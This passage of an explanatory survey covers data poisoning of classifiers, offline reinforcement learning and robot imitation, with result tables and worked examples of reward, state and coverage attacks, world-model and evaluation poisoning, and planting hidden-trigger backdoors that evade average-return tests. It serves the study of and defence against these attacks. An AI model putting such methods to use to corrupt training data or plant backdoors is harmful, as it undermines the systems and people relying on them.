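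| Model and data | Clean accuracy (%) | Fixed-rule flips, 3% | 2022 attack, 3% | Gradient canceling, 3% | Gradient canceling, 10% | Gradient canceling, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35 | 1.52 | 2.79 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
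| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95 | 0.16 | 5.54 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65 | – | 4.42 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

The damage rises quickly and then levels off, largely because the attack imitates a target model. The target for ResNet-18 was only 21.69 points less accurate than the clean model, so imitating it more closely could add little damage beyond that. Poison at 3% caused nearly two thirds of that loss. A different target might have produced a different curve.

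Part of the damage also came from pixel values outside the range of the clean images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to that range, the accuracy losses at 3% poisoning fell to 11.28 points for logistic regression, 3.25 for the three-layer network and 5.87 for the convolutional network. The newest attack, by Liao and colleagues in 2026, did about half as much damage as this clipped poison to logistic regression but slightly more to a similar simple network. Deep networks on MNIST lost less accuracy than logistic regression in all these comparisons.

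For regression, the proof about unlimited data gives little idea of how much accuracy a model loses when values have to be plausible. In Solla and Royset's test, which is more informative, small label changes doubled the error of a penalised regression.

### Why the same 3% does 2 points of damage or 33

Suya and colleagues kept the corrupted fraction at 3% and varied the dataset. They gave the adversary full knowledge, ran four leading attacks against undefended linear classifiers, and reported the most damaging result. The four attacks usually did similar damage on the same dataset, so the choice of attack mattered less than the choice of dataset. The table shows their results for the support vector machine; logistic regression gave similar results.

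| Dataset | Clean error (%) | Rise in error (points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam filtering) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
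| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The last two columns describe the data along a linear classifier's weight vector, the only direction that affects its predictions. Separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes in that direction, spread is the standard deviation within a class, and the permitted range is the distance between the most extreme poison records the adversary may use. A classifier resists poisoning if the classes are far apart and compact and the adversary cannot place records far outside them. Clean accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. Without its borderline emails, the Enron filter made almost no errors on clean data, but it was the most vulnerable model.

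Suya and colleagues solved a one-dimensional case exactly, and it shows why the permitted range of the data matters so much. The records of the two classes scatter around −2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier uses the hinge loss. This loss is zero for a record at least 1 beyond the boundary on its correct side, and otherwise grows in proportion to how far the record falls short of that point. The classifier's weight can only be 1 or −1, so poison can shift the boundary or swap the sides it assigns to the two classes. The most damaging poison records lie at the two ends of the permitted range, −u and u, and have the wrong labels.

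The correct classifier has a loss of 1 + u on each poison record and the reversed one has none, but the reversed classifier's average loss on clean records is about 2.92 higher. With 3% poison, training therefore selects the reversed classifier once 0.03(1 + u) exceeds 2.92, at a u of about 96, and the error becomes 97.7%. At smaller values of u, the adversary can only move the boundary, which raises the error from 2.28% to at most 2.36%. If the class centres are at −0.5 and 0.5, reversal requires a u of only about 27. An ordinary linear model can also shrink its weight, so its accuracy would fall less suddenly.

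For linear classifiers in general, Suya and colleagues prove a ceiling:

$$\text{poisoned error} \;\le\; \text{clean loss} + \varepsilon \cdot \ell(\text{permitted range})$$

With the hinge loss, ℓ(r) is 1 + r. If the permitted range r along the clean model's weight vector is 4, 3% poison can raise the error to at most the clean loss plus 0.15, or 15 percentage points. For a dataset like Enron, where the range is very wide, this limit is too high to be useful.

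The table shows a correlation across seven datasets, two of them nearly the same. Suya and colleagues also varied the data deliberately, by training linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from a series of image networks, each better trained than the last. As the features improved, the classes moved further apart and the damage fell, with a correlation of −0.98 between the rise in error and each ratio. Good features can therefore give a classifier some resistance to poisoning, provided that the network supplying them was trained on clean data.

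### An error that no learner can avoid

Better features cannot help if the poisoned data fit two different truths equally well. Suppose a car learns when to stop from 100 records, and an adversary wrote 10 of them:

| Records in the training set | Number | If the car should stop in fog | If the car should go in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, "go" | 80 | clean | clean |
| Fog, "stop" | 10 | clean | poison |
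| Fog, "go" | 10 | poison | clean |

The learner receives the same 100 records in both cases. Stopping in fog is wrong in the second case and going is wrong in the first, so either choice gives the wrong answer for every foggy road in one of the cases. Foggy roads make up 10 of the 90 clean records, so the error in that case is 11%. Tossing a coin in fog gives an expected error of 5.6% in both cases. In general, the two figures are ε/(1 − ε) and half of that, where ε is the adversary's share of the whole training set. Neither collecting more data in the same proportions nor changing the training method helps. If the learner predicts a number, such as a safe speed, the unavoidable error also grows with the range of values the adversary may enter.

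Learning theorists call arbitrary records added by an adversary "malicious noise", and Lu and colleagues point out that the theory mostly concerns worst-case distributions. The worst case here is a group of inputs just common enough for the adversary to match, about which records outside the group give no information. Real data are usually less vulnerable, so a convolutional network can lose only 1.11 points of accuracy to 3% poison. The argument also sets no upper limit on the loss, as the Enron result shows. A few records from the group that are known to be clean would show the learner which answer is right, so the minimum loss applies only to a learner with no trusted data or other outside knowledge.

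A related conjecture about targeted attacks, summarised by Suya and colleagues, is that a training set of N records can tolerate a number of poison records proportional to N/n, where n is the number of clean records the most data-efficient learner needs to get the targeted prediction right. If the conjecture holds, a training set can tolerate a tenth as much poison for a prediction that takes 1,000 records to learn as for one that takes 100.

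### Damage that average accuracy hides

Poisoning can concentrate errors in one class. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound and relabelled 48 training recordings of trucks as cars, 0.5% of all the labels. The classifier then misclassified 95.7% of trucks as cars (confidence interval 88.4% to 100%), while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so the 48 changed labels covered roughly one in six truck recordings.

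If an attack harms only one class, overall accuracy can fall by no more than that class's share of the test records. Even if the clean model had detected every truck, missing 96% of them after the attack would have lowered accuracy by only 2.9 points. The measured loss was zero, so the clean model had probably been missing many trucks already, or gains in other classes offset the loss. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, by contrast, random flips lowered a score that weights every class equally by about as much as they lowered accuracy, which suggests that the damage was spread across the classes.

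Average accuracy may also hide differences between training runs. The losses from the 2022 attack varied by less than 0.1 points over three runs, as did those from Liao and colleagues' attack over five, so chance does not explain the damage. These figures cover only the spread of the losses, so they do not show whether poisoning makes training less repeatable. Lu and colleagues started every retraining for the 2023 results from the same random seed, which makes the attacks easier to compare but leaves the variation between runs unmeasured.

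Poisoning can make a classifier's confidence wrong without lowering its accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Suppose random flips corrupt 20% of the labels of images that are otherwise easy to recognise. A model that fits those labels as well as possible will give the true class a probability of 0.8. It will report 80% confidence even though it still chooses the right class almost every time. A car that hands control to its driver below 90% confidence would then do so constantly. Optimised poison might have the opposite effect and make a model confident in its errors. Khan and Abusaqer, Suya and colleagues, and Lu and colleagues measured accuracy or error but not calibration. Zhao and colleagues warn that existing metrics are often too coarse to capture the subtler effects of poisoning.

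## How corrupted logs change a learned policy

A policy's mistakes, unlike an image classifier's, affect one another because each action helps determine which state the agent meets next. A learner that plans ahead also uses its value estimate for one state to calculate the values of earlier states. Corrupted records can therefore change decisions in situations that those records do not describe.

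### How one error spreads

Most offline reinforcement learning methods estimate a value Q(s, a), the discounted return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each estimate depends on others:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here r is the average reward recorded for that action, s′ is the state that followed, and 𝔼 averages over the next states in the log. Suppose an action appears in three records and an adversary raises one of their rewards by 10. The average reward is then 3.3 too high. With γ = 0.99, the value of a state that leads to that action 50 steps later is still about 2 too high. If every reward along a route is too high by δ, the errors add up to δ(1 + γ + γ² + …), which can reach δ/(1 − γ), or 100 times δ at γ = 0.99.

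Errors in the estimated action values harm the policy when they favour some actions over others. An equal error on every action would leave their ranking, and so the policy, unchanged. The maximum in the formula also passes overestimates back to earlier states more readily than underestimates, because it uses the value of whichever action is rated highest.

An imitator has no value estimates, but one error can cause others by changing which states it visits. Suppose it takes a wrong action with probability p at each of T steps until its first mistake, which leads to states the demonstrations never covered, where every action it takes is wrong. A mistake at the first step spoils T steps and one at the second spoils T − 1, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most about pT²/2. The classic bound, usually stated as pT², also grows with the square of the episode length. At p = 1%, this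 agent spoils about half a step on average in a 10-step episode and 37 steps in a 100-step one. A classifier with the same error rate would get an average of one in 100 separate predictions wrong.

Growth with the square of episode length is a worst case. Many agents can recover from a small mistake, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives conditions under which the data needed for good imitation do not grow with episode length. But corrupted demonstrations raise the error rate itself. Even for a learner designed to withstand them, the guarantee in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022) includes an error term proportional to the corrupted fraction.

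### What each false entry teaches the learner

A transition has four parts, and the effect of falsifying one depends on how the learner uses it.

| False entry | Effect on an imitator | Effect on a learner that estimates values |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | None, because it ignores rewards | A bad action seems to pay, or a good one seems not to |
| Action | It copies an action that nobody took | It credits the outcome to the wrong action |
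| State | It takes the recorded action in the wrong situation | It expects the outcome in the wrong situation |
| Next state | None, if the false state appears nowhere else in the log | It expects the action to lead somewhere better or worse than it does |

*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) tested random errors of all four kinds, adding noise of about one standard deviation to 30% of the transitions. Two leading value-based learners, EDAC and MSG, were vulnerable, particularly to false states and next states. Behaviour cloning lost only 0.4% of its performance on average, but two of the four kinds of error cannot affect it, so the average understates the damage from the other two.

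*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) tests learners under random and adversarial corruption, each affecting 30% of the data. The random corruption uses noise scaled to the spread of the data. The adversarial corruption uses a previously trained value function to find the changes that should do the most harm.

### How thin coverage makes an attack cheaper

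A single decision with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure shows how much coverage matters. Each action appears 500 times in the first log below, while action A appears only 20 times in the second, with the same success rate.

| | Action A | Action B | False rewards needed to make B look better | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced log | 300 successes in 500 | 250 successes in 500 | 51 | 5.1% |
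| Thin coverage of A | 12 successes in 20 | 490 successes in 980 | 3 | 0.3% |

In the balanced log, turning 50 of A's successes into failures ties A with B at 50%, and a 51st change makes B look better. In the thin log, two such changes produce the tie, and a third lowers A's recorded success rate to 45%. The adversary could instead turn B's failures into successes, but in the thin log that would take 99 changes. The adversary needs the fewest changes when it targets the action with the fewest records, whatever the total size of the log.

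With so few records of A, the log is unreliable even without an adversary. If A truly succeeds 60% of the time, 20 uncorrupted trials will contain nine or fewer successes about 13% of the time, and the learner will then choose B. A learner that penalises rarely recorded actions might choose B even on the clean log. The penalty protects against false records that make a rare action look good, but does not help when the rare action really is better.

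### Forcing the learner to adopt a chosen policy

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, gave the founding formulation of these attacks. Their learner estimates the average reward and the likely next states for each action, then calculates the best policy as if those estimates were true. The adversary knows the log and the learning method and may change only the rewards. It wants the learner to adopt a particular policy π†, with the smallest possible change from the original rewards r⁰:

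$$\min_{r}\; \lVert r - r^{0} \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q\big(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)\big) \ge Q(s,a) + \text{margin}, \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and all } a \ne \pi^{\dagger}(s)$$

The learner calculates Q from the poisoned rewards r, so this is again a bilevel problem. Unlike with most of the attacks on classifiers, an ordinary solver can find the global optimum when there are finitely many states and actions. The constraint makes the chosen action the best one in every state, so the maximum in the Q formula disappears and all the constraints become linear.

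Ma and colleagues prove that a solution always exists, provided every action appears at least once in every state. The adversary can write down a table of values in which its chosen action is best in every state, then work backwards to rewards that would produce that table. An adversary with unlimited control over rewards can therefore teach this learner any policy.

They also bound the cost. If the cost is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards, then

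$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\, n_{\min} \;\le\; \text{cost} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\, N$$

where N is the number of transitions and n_min is the smallest number of records for any action in any state. Δ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the clean value of another action exceeds that of the adversary's action, plus the margin. In the single-decision example, γ is 0 and Δ is about 0.1. The lower bound is 25 for the balanced log and 1 for the thin one, while reaching a tie actually costs 50 and 2. The factor 1 − γ reflects the amplification described earlier, since small changes to many rewards can add up to a large change in value.

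Their smallest experiment has two states, four records and γ = 0.9. Staying in either state earns 1 and moving earns 0, so the best policy is to stay. The attack swaps these rewards, and the learner then moves at every step. The size of the attack, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared reward changes, is 2. They also lowered all four rewards by 1, which is a change of the same size. This cut the value of every action by 10 but did not change the policy, so the size of a reward change is a poor guide to its effect on the policy.

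In larger examples, the necessary changes were small relative to the original rewards. Two attacks in a grid world, where an agent walks from cell to cell, changed the agent's route by altering the rewards by 12% and 3.4% of their original size. The largest changes were mostly near the starting cell, where a reward has the most effect on the value of the route from the start. A third attack, on 400 records from a simulated vehicle, altered the rewards by 0.65% and made the controller steer to a different point from the intended one.

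As in Solla and Royset's test, these percentages measure the total size of the changes, not the share of records altered. Ma and colleagues note that measuring the size of the changes differently yields attacks that alter only a few records. Their learner is also unusual in treating every average as accurate, however few records support it.

### Rewards poisoned without knowledge of the learner

Modern offline learners use neural networks and avoid actions that the log does not support. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attacked several of them without knowing which one the developer would use. Their adversary sees the whole log, works out which well-supported policies are good and which are bad, and changes the rewards so that the good policies look bad and the bad ones look good.

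The comparison attack reverses the sign of 30% of the rewards, chosen at random. The optimised attack has the same limits on the largest single change and on the total change, but can spread the total over a different number of records. The table shows average scores over five training runs on simulated robots, on a scale where 0 is roughly a random policy's score and 100 an expert's. CQL, IQL and TD3+BC are offline learners that stay close to the logged actions in different ways.

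| Log and learner | Clean | 30% reversed at random | Optimised, same budget | All rewards reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert data, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert data, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed-quality data, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2d, medium data, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2d, mixed-quality data, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
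| Hopper, mixed-quality data, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

Random reversal did almost all its damage on the last log. On the other five, it lowered the combined score by 3.5%, while the optimised attack lowered it by 25%. But the optimised column does not always show the worst case. Two older attacks, which Xu and colleagues adapted from trial-and-error learning, each did more damage on one log, and one of them cut the score for HalfCheetah with mixed-quality data to 1.7.

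CQL kept 83% of its score on the medium Walker2d log even when every reward was reversed. A single reasonably good policy had produced that log, so a learner that stayed close to the recorded actions had few bad ones to choose from. The logs with more varied behaviour contained more bad actions that false rewards could reinforce.

### Small changes to rare sequences

An adversary who can alter states and actions may do more harm than one who can alter only rewards. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind. The attack finds rare sequences of behaviour, such as turns in a driving log that mostly shows a car going straight, and alters them slightly so that they resemble common ones. The learner then has fewer examples of what to do in unusual situations.

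Their argument begins with the concentrability coefficient C, the largest ratio of a state-action pair's frequency under the policy to its frequency in the log. A known bound on the error in value estimates is proportional to C/(1 − γ). For a sequence of l steps, the ratio can grow to C^l. If each step of a five-step manoeuvre is twice as frequent under the policy as in the log, the ratio for the whole manoeuvre is 2^5 = 32. This raises the upper bound on the error, but the error itself may grow more slowly.

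Zhou and colleagues altered 1% of the data, changing each number in a state or action by at most 5% of the largest number in it. They tested four learners on three simulated robots and on CARLA, a driving simulator. Returns fell by 83% on average, and by 90% when the adversary used a trained network to pick out similar behaviours. On the driving task, returns fell by an average of 68% without the network and 85% with it.

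The attacks damaged behaviour cloning as much as they damaged the learners that estimate values. The weaker attack cut its return from 3,450 to 384 on Hopper and from 384 to 128 in the driving simulator. Random noise on 30% of the records had barely affected behaviour cloning in the 2023 experiments, so which records are changed, and how, appears to matter far more than how many. The size of the effect is still surprising, because 99% of the demonstrations were unaltered and the changes to the rest were small. Deleting the rare sequences did less harm than altering them, so the loss of coverage alone does not explain the damage. An independent replication would make the result more convincing.

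Further tests of CQL on Walker2d varied how much data the adversary could access and how much it poisoned. An adversary with access to only 1% of the data still cut the return by 70%. Poisoning 1% of the data cut the return by 86%, and raising the poisoned fraction to 5% increased that reduction only to 90%.

Both these results and those of Xu and colleagues include CQL on Walker2d, which allows a cautious comparison. Reward changes with a budget equal to reversing 30% of the rewards lowered the score by 11%, while small changes to the states and actions in 1% of the data lowered the return by 86%. The logs may differ, and the adversary in the second case could train a similar agent before designing the attack. Still, the contrast fits the results for reversed rewards. A learner that stays close to logged actions can perform adequately with poor rewards, but it relies on the log to match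 actions to states.

### Spending the budget unequally

Attacks usually limit the change to each poisoned record by the same amount. Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, limited the total change across the log and allowed larger changes to more influential records. They measured influence by the temporal-difference error, the gap between the value the learner assigns to a record and the value implied by its reward and next state.

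If one record in 100 has an error of 10 and the others have errors of 0.1, the best unequal allocation makes the quantity that the attack maximises about five times as large as an equal allocation does. That quantity only approximates the harm, because the derivation leaves out the Hessian, so the allocation is optimal only for this simplified problem.

The table shows the average return over five training runs on Walker2d under the most damaging of seven budget settings. BCQ and BEAR are two more offline learners that stay close to the logged actions.

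| Learner | Clean | Random noise | Harmful direction, random records | Influential records, equal limits | Influential records, unequal changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 1,653 | 652 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 1,524 | 565 | 411 |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,291 | 1,197 |

Random noise reduced CQL's return by 15%, while pushing randomly chosen records in a harmful direction reduced it by 43%. Choosing influential records raised the loss to 75%, and distributing the changes unequally raised it to 82%. Most of the additional loss compared with noise came from the direction of the changes and the choice of records.

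Qiu and colleagues' method gave the lowest return in 27 of the 28 combinations of learner and budget setting, although they write that it always did. In the other combination, equal limits did more damage to CQL. The loss from the unequal attack depended strongly on the budget setting, ranging from 28% to 82% for CQL and from 14% to 33% for IQL, which started from a much lower return. In some settings, attacking random records hurt IQL more than attacking influential ones with equal limits.

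### False next states in a learned world model

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. To choose an action, the agent simulates possible action sequences in the model and carries out the first step of the best one. False next states in the logs can make a harmful sequence look good, even if the rewards are unchanged.

Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked an agent of this kind, TD-MPC2, in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*. Developers often train such a model on a large general log and then adapt it with a smaller one from a particular robot. In the experiments, the model had already learned from a million clean transitions. The adversary could alter the next states in 10% of the 5,000 transitions used to adapt it. Those 500 transitions are 0.05% of all the training data.

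The attack has two stages because solving the full bilevel problem takes too much computation. It first searches for a harmful world model whose predictions stay close to the truth, then chooses false next states that make ordinary training move the learned model towards the harmful one. The table gives average returns over ten runs. The last column shows the results when the experimenters installed the harmful model directly, which an adversary who can only alter data cannot do.

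| Task | Clean | Random changes | Optimised poison | Harmful model installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
| Humanoid, running | 584 | 567 | 515 | 189 |
| Dog, walking | 798 | 794 | 748 | 523 |
| Dog, running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Cheetah, running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Hand, twirling a pen | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 2,743 |
| Hand, reaching | 743 | 664 | 606 | 410 |
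| Arm, pushing | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
| Arm, football | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |
| Arm, lifting a cube | 193 | 178 | 175 | 136 |
| Arm, picking up a cube | 161 | 158 | 147 | 117 |
| Arm, stacking cubes | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

The optimised poison lowered returns by between 4% and 25%, averaging 13% across the tasks. Random changes lowered them by 7% on average, but did more harm than the optimised poison on pushing and stacking. For pen-twirling, returns varied so much between runs that the difference between random and optimised changes means little. Installing the harmful model directly lowered returns by 39% on average, so the false records usually had only part of the intended effect.

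These losses are much smaller than those in the coverage attack, although the poisoned share of the adaptation data was ten times as large. The agent here started with a good model and planned only three steps ahead before observing the real state again, which may have kept prediction errors from accumulating. Hu and colleagues also chose settings that kept the poison hard to detect, and settings that hid it less well did more harm. Adding clean adaptation data while keeping the number of poisoned records fixed weakened the attack.

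In a log stored as continuous trajectories, each state normally appears twice, as the next state of one transition and the starting state of the following one. An attack that changes only one copy leaves a contradiction that a developer can check for, so Hu and colleagues tested a version that changes both. Poisoning 5% of the records this way reduced the walking humanoid's return from 868 to 784, so the check alone would not stop the attack.

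### Corrupting the estimate used to approve a policy

Developers may also use logs to decide whether a policy is good enough to deploy. A hospital cannot try a treatment policy on patients just to measure its return, so it may estimate the return from records of what doctors did. This is called off-policy evaluation. If an adversary corrupts the estimate, developers may approve a bad policy or reject a good one, even if the policy was learned from clean data.

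*Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks on five estimators across five simulated tasks, two of them medical. The adversary knows the log, the policy and the estimator, and makes limited changes to the recorded states. It finds the most influential records using the same kind of hypergradient as attacks on classifiers.

Corrupting 3% to 5% of the states produced an error of more than 340% in the estimated value of a policy for treating HIV. The estimator was Bellman residual minimisation, which fits Q-values to the log. The fit included an L2 penalty, which did not prevent this error, but there was no unpenalised run to show whether the penalty reduced it.

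Other estimators reweight the recorded episodes, giving more weight to those whose actions were more probable under the evaluated policy than under the doctors' decisions. An episode's weight is the product of the ratios between these two probabilities at each step, so errors multiply. If each ratio is 10% too high, the weight of a 50-step episode is about 117 times its correct value.

No estimator was reliable on every task. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, erred by at most 0.1% on the HIV task but by 100% on Mountain Car, a simple driving problem. Bellman residual minimisation showed the opposite pattern, with an error below 0.1% on Mountain Car. Because Lobo and colleagues designed the poison separately for each estimator, a developer who compares several estimates might notice that one differs from the rest.

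Random changes of the same size caused no significant error in the tests. On the HIV and cancer tasks, harmful changes to randomly chosen records did almost as much damage as changes to the most influential ones, probably because all the records had similar influence. Guarding only the records that look most influential would not help much in such cases.

### Robots that copy bad demonstrations

Most of these experiments took place in simulation, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, measured the effect of bad demonstrations on a real robot arm. They were studying how to remove demonstrations after training and did not search for the most harmful ones, so their results do not show how much damage an optimised attack could do.

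The robot had to carry a cup and set it down. Of the 130 demonstrations, 30 showed the cup being released at the wrong point, which knocked over the target object. The experimenters trained one policy on all 130 demonstrations and another on the 100 good ones, then tested each in 20 trials from the same starting positions. They did this with ACT, a network trained from scratch, and with π0.5, a large pretrained model.

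| Model | Successes after training on 100 good demonstrations | Successes after adding 30 bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| π0.5 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Bad demonstrations made up 23% of the data, but the robot failed in 75% and 90% of the trials, so it did not simply copy good and bad behaviour in proportion to their numbers. With π0.5, 17 of the 18 failures were of the same kind, and the robot consistently released the cup at nearly the same wrong angle. Unlike random noise, the bad demonstrations were consistent with one another, so their effects did not cancel out.

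The bad demonstrations differed from the good ones mainly in a short stretch before the release, which made up 8.6% of the bad demonstrations' frames. The harm also depended on where the cup started, so it might not have shown up in a few trials from favourable positions. The experimenters tested the policies one after another instead of alternating them, so changes in the equipment may account for some of the difference, though probably not for a fall from 19 successes to two.

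The same kind of contamination did less harm in a simulated task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. Li and colleagues mirrored 80 of the 286 demonstrations (28%) so that they led to the wrong place, and the success rate fell by only 14.8 percentage points. The share of bad demonstrations therefore does not by itself predict how often a robot will fail.

An adversary may be able to change a learned policy without altering the demonstrations. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) describes attacks on collision meshes, the simplified shapes that a simulator uses to calculate contact between objects. A robot that practises with a false shape can learn a grip that fails on the real object. Other attacks on imitation learning aim to cause errors only when a trigger is present, including those in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) and *!Imperio,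 smolVLA* (2026). The latter added at most three poisoned episodes to 320 clean ones.

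## Hidden triggers in policies and language-model agents

The attacks on logs described so far lower a policy's ordinary return, which a developer can measure before deployment, whereas a backdoor does harm only when its trigger is present.

### How a backdoor forms

A backdoor forms when training repeatedly pairs a rare signal with a chosen action. Suppose a driving policy accelerates with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where the score u is w·x + v·t. Here x holds the ordinary inputs, t is 1 if the signal is present and 0 if it is not, and w and v are weights. After each record, training with step size η changes the signal's weight as follows:

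$$v \leftarrow v + \eta\,(y - p)\,t$$

The label y is 1 if the recorded action was to accelerate and 0 otherwise. Clean records never contain the signal, so their t is 0 and only the poisoned records change v, all in the same direction.

If the clean policy accelerates about 5% of the time in a given situation (u = −3) and η is 0.5, eight poisoned records raise that probability above 50% when the signal is present, and about 50 raise it to 95%. These counts are the same whether the log contains ten thousand clean records or ten million. Without the signal, v·t is zero and the policy acts as before. The calculation leaves out the poisoned records' effect on w, which the clean records largely undo.

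A neural network usually has enough spare capacity to learn a trigger as well as its task. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) formalises this for classifiers. It defines memorisation capacity as the number of extra sets of inputs, irrelevant to the real task, that a type of model can memorise while still classifying correctly on the real task. If this capacity is zero for the triggers available to the adversary, no backdoor of the kind the paper defines can succeed. If it is at least k, the adversary can plant k backdoors at once.

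### Why average return and test accuracy miss it

The adversary wants a high attack success rate and normal clean performance. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) defines normal by comparison with a policy the same learner produced from clean training. The adversary can achieve both by choosing a trigger that ordinary states never contain.

Suppose the trigger does turn up by accident, in 1 episode in 10,000. The policy's return averages 1,000 in ordinary episodes and is 0 in triggered ones, so the trigger lowers its overall average by 0.1, to 999.9. If ordinary returns have a standard deviation of 50, the average over 1,000 test episodes has a standard error of about 1.6, about 16 times that drop. The developer would need about a million episodes to detect the drop, and would also have to know a clean policy's average return just as precisely.

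The developer could look for individual failures instead, but a test of 1,000 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no trigger. A 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once requires about 30,000 episodes. If the car also crashes once in 1,000 episodes for ordinary reasons, those 30,000 episodes will contain about 30 ordinary crashes and three triggered ones, with no obvious way to tell them apart. A classifier's test accuracy has the same weakness, because one triggered image in a test set of 10,000 can lower it by at most 0.01 percentage points.

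The rate of 1 in 10,000 applies to ordinary driving. An adversary who places the trigger on a road can make it appear in every episode there, and the average return on that road is then 0. A developer who knew the trigger could find the problem in a few dozen episodes, but developers usually don't know what to look for.

### Backdoors in policies

In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) were the first to plant backdoors in offline reinforcement learning through the logged training data. They replaced 10% of the transitions with false ones that paired a trigger signal with a harmful action and a high reward. They trained agents with nine learning algorithms on each of four simulated tasks, three with robots and one with a car.

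Without the trigger, returns fell by 3.4% on average. When the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, returns fell by 63% on Hopper, 54% on HalfCheetah, 65% on Walker2D and 47% on the driving task. Twenty steps are 2% of a robot's episode but about 10% of a typical driving episode. Spreading the 20 trigger steps over a robot's episode lowered returns by only 13% to 28%, probably because a robot can often recover from one bad step.

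The driving figure needs some care because five of the nine learners had hardly learned to drive, with normal returns below 50, while the best clean agent earned 440. Among the three that drove well, behaviour cloning and CQL each lost about 36% and IQL lost 9%. Behaviour cloning was among the more vulnerable learners overall, losing an average of 60% across the four tasks. It ignores false rewards, but this poison also changed the recorded actions.

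Further training on clean data hardly helped, changing the return under the trigger by −0.9% to 8.1%, depending on the task. A common method for detecting poisoned records found 12.5% to 49.5% of them on average.

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describes a way to plant a backdoor without altering any record. Developers often train their own agent against ready-made agents they have downloaded. In this attack, the downloaded opponent makes only legal moves, but it sometimes gives a signal and subtly rewards the learner for responding badly. The abstract reports 3% data corruption, a peak attack success rate above 90% and an 80% fall in return.

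The 3% is the probability, during training, that the opponent starts to give the signal, not the share of false records in a log. The peak success rate of 91.3% comes from one of 12 combinations of game, learning algorithm and network type. Across all 12, the rate ranged from 31% to 91% and averaged 57%. The fall of 80% or more required the opponent to spend about 30% of its playing time on the signal. The table shows the results for PPO, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. Unlike a convolutional network, a recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier frames.

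| Game and network | Attack success rate (%) | Return, no signal | Return, signal in 10% of play | Return, signal in 30% of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, convolutional | 34.4 | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong, recurrent | 48.0 | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing, convolutional | 35.0 | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing, recurrent | 91.3 | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround, convolutional | 67.3 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
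| Surround, recurrent | 83.2 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

When the signal appeared in 10% of play, the boxing agent with the 91.3% success rate lost only 18% of its return. Networks with memory were more vulnerable in all three games. Liu and colleagues suggest that such networks are better at connecting a response with a later reward.

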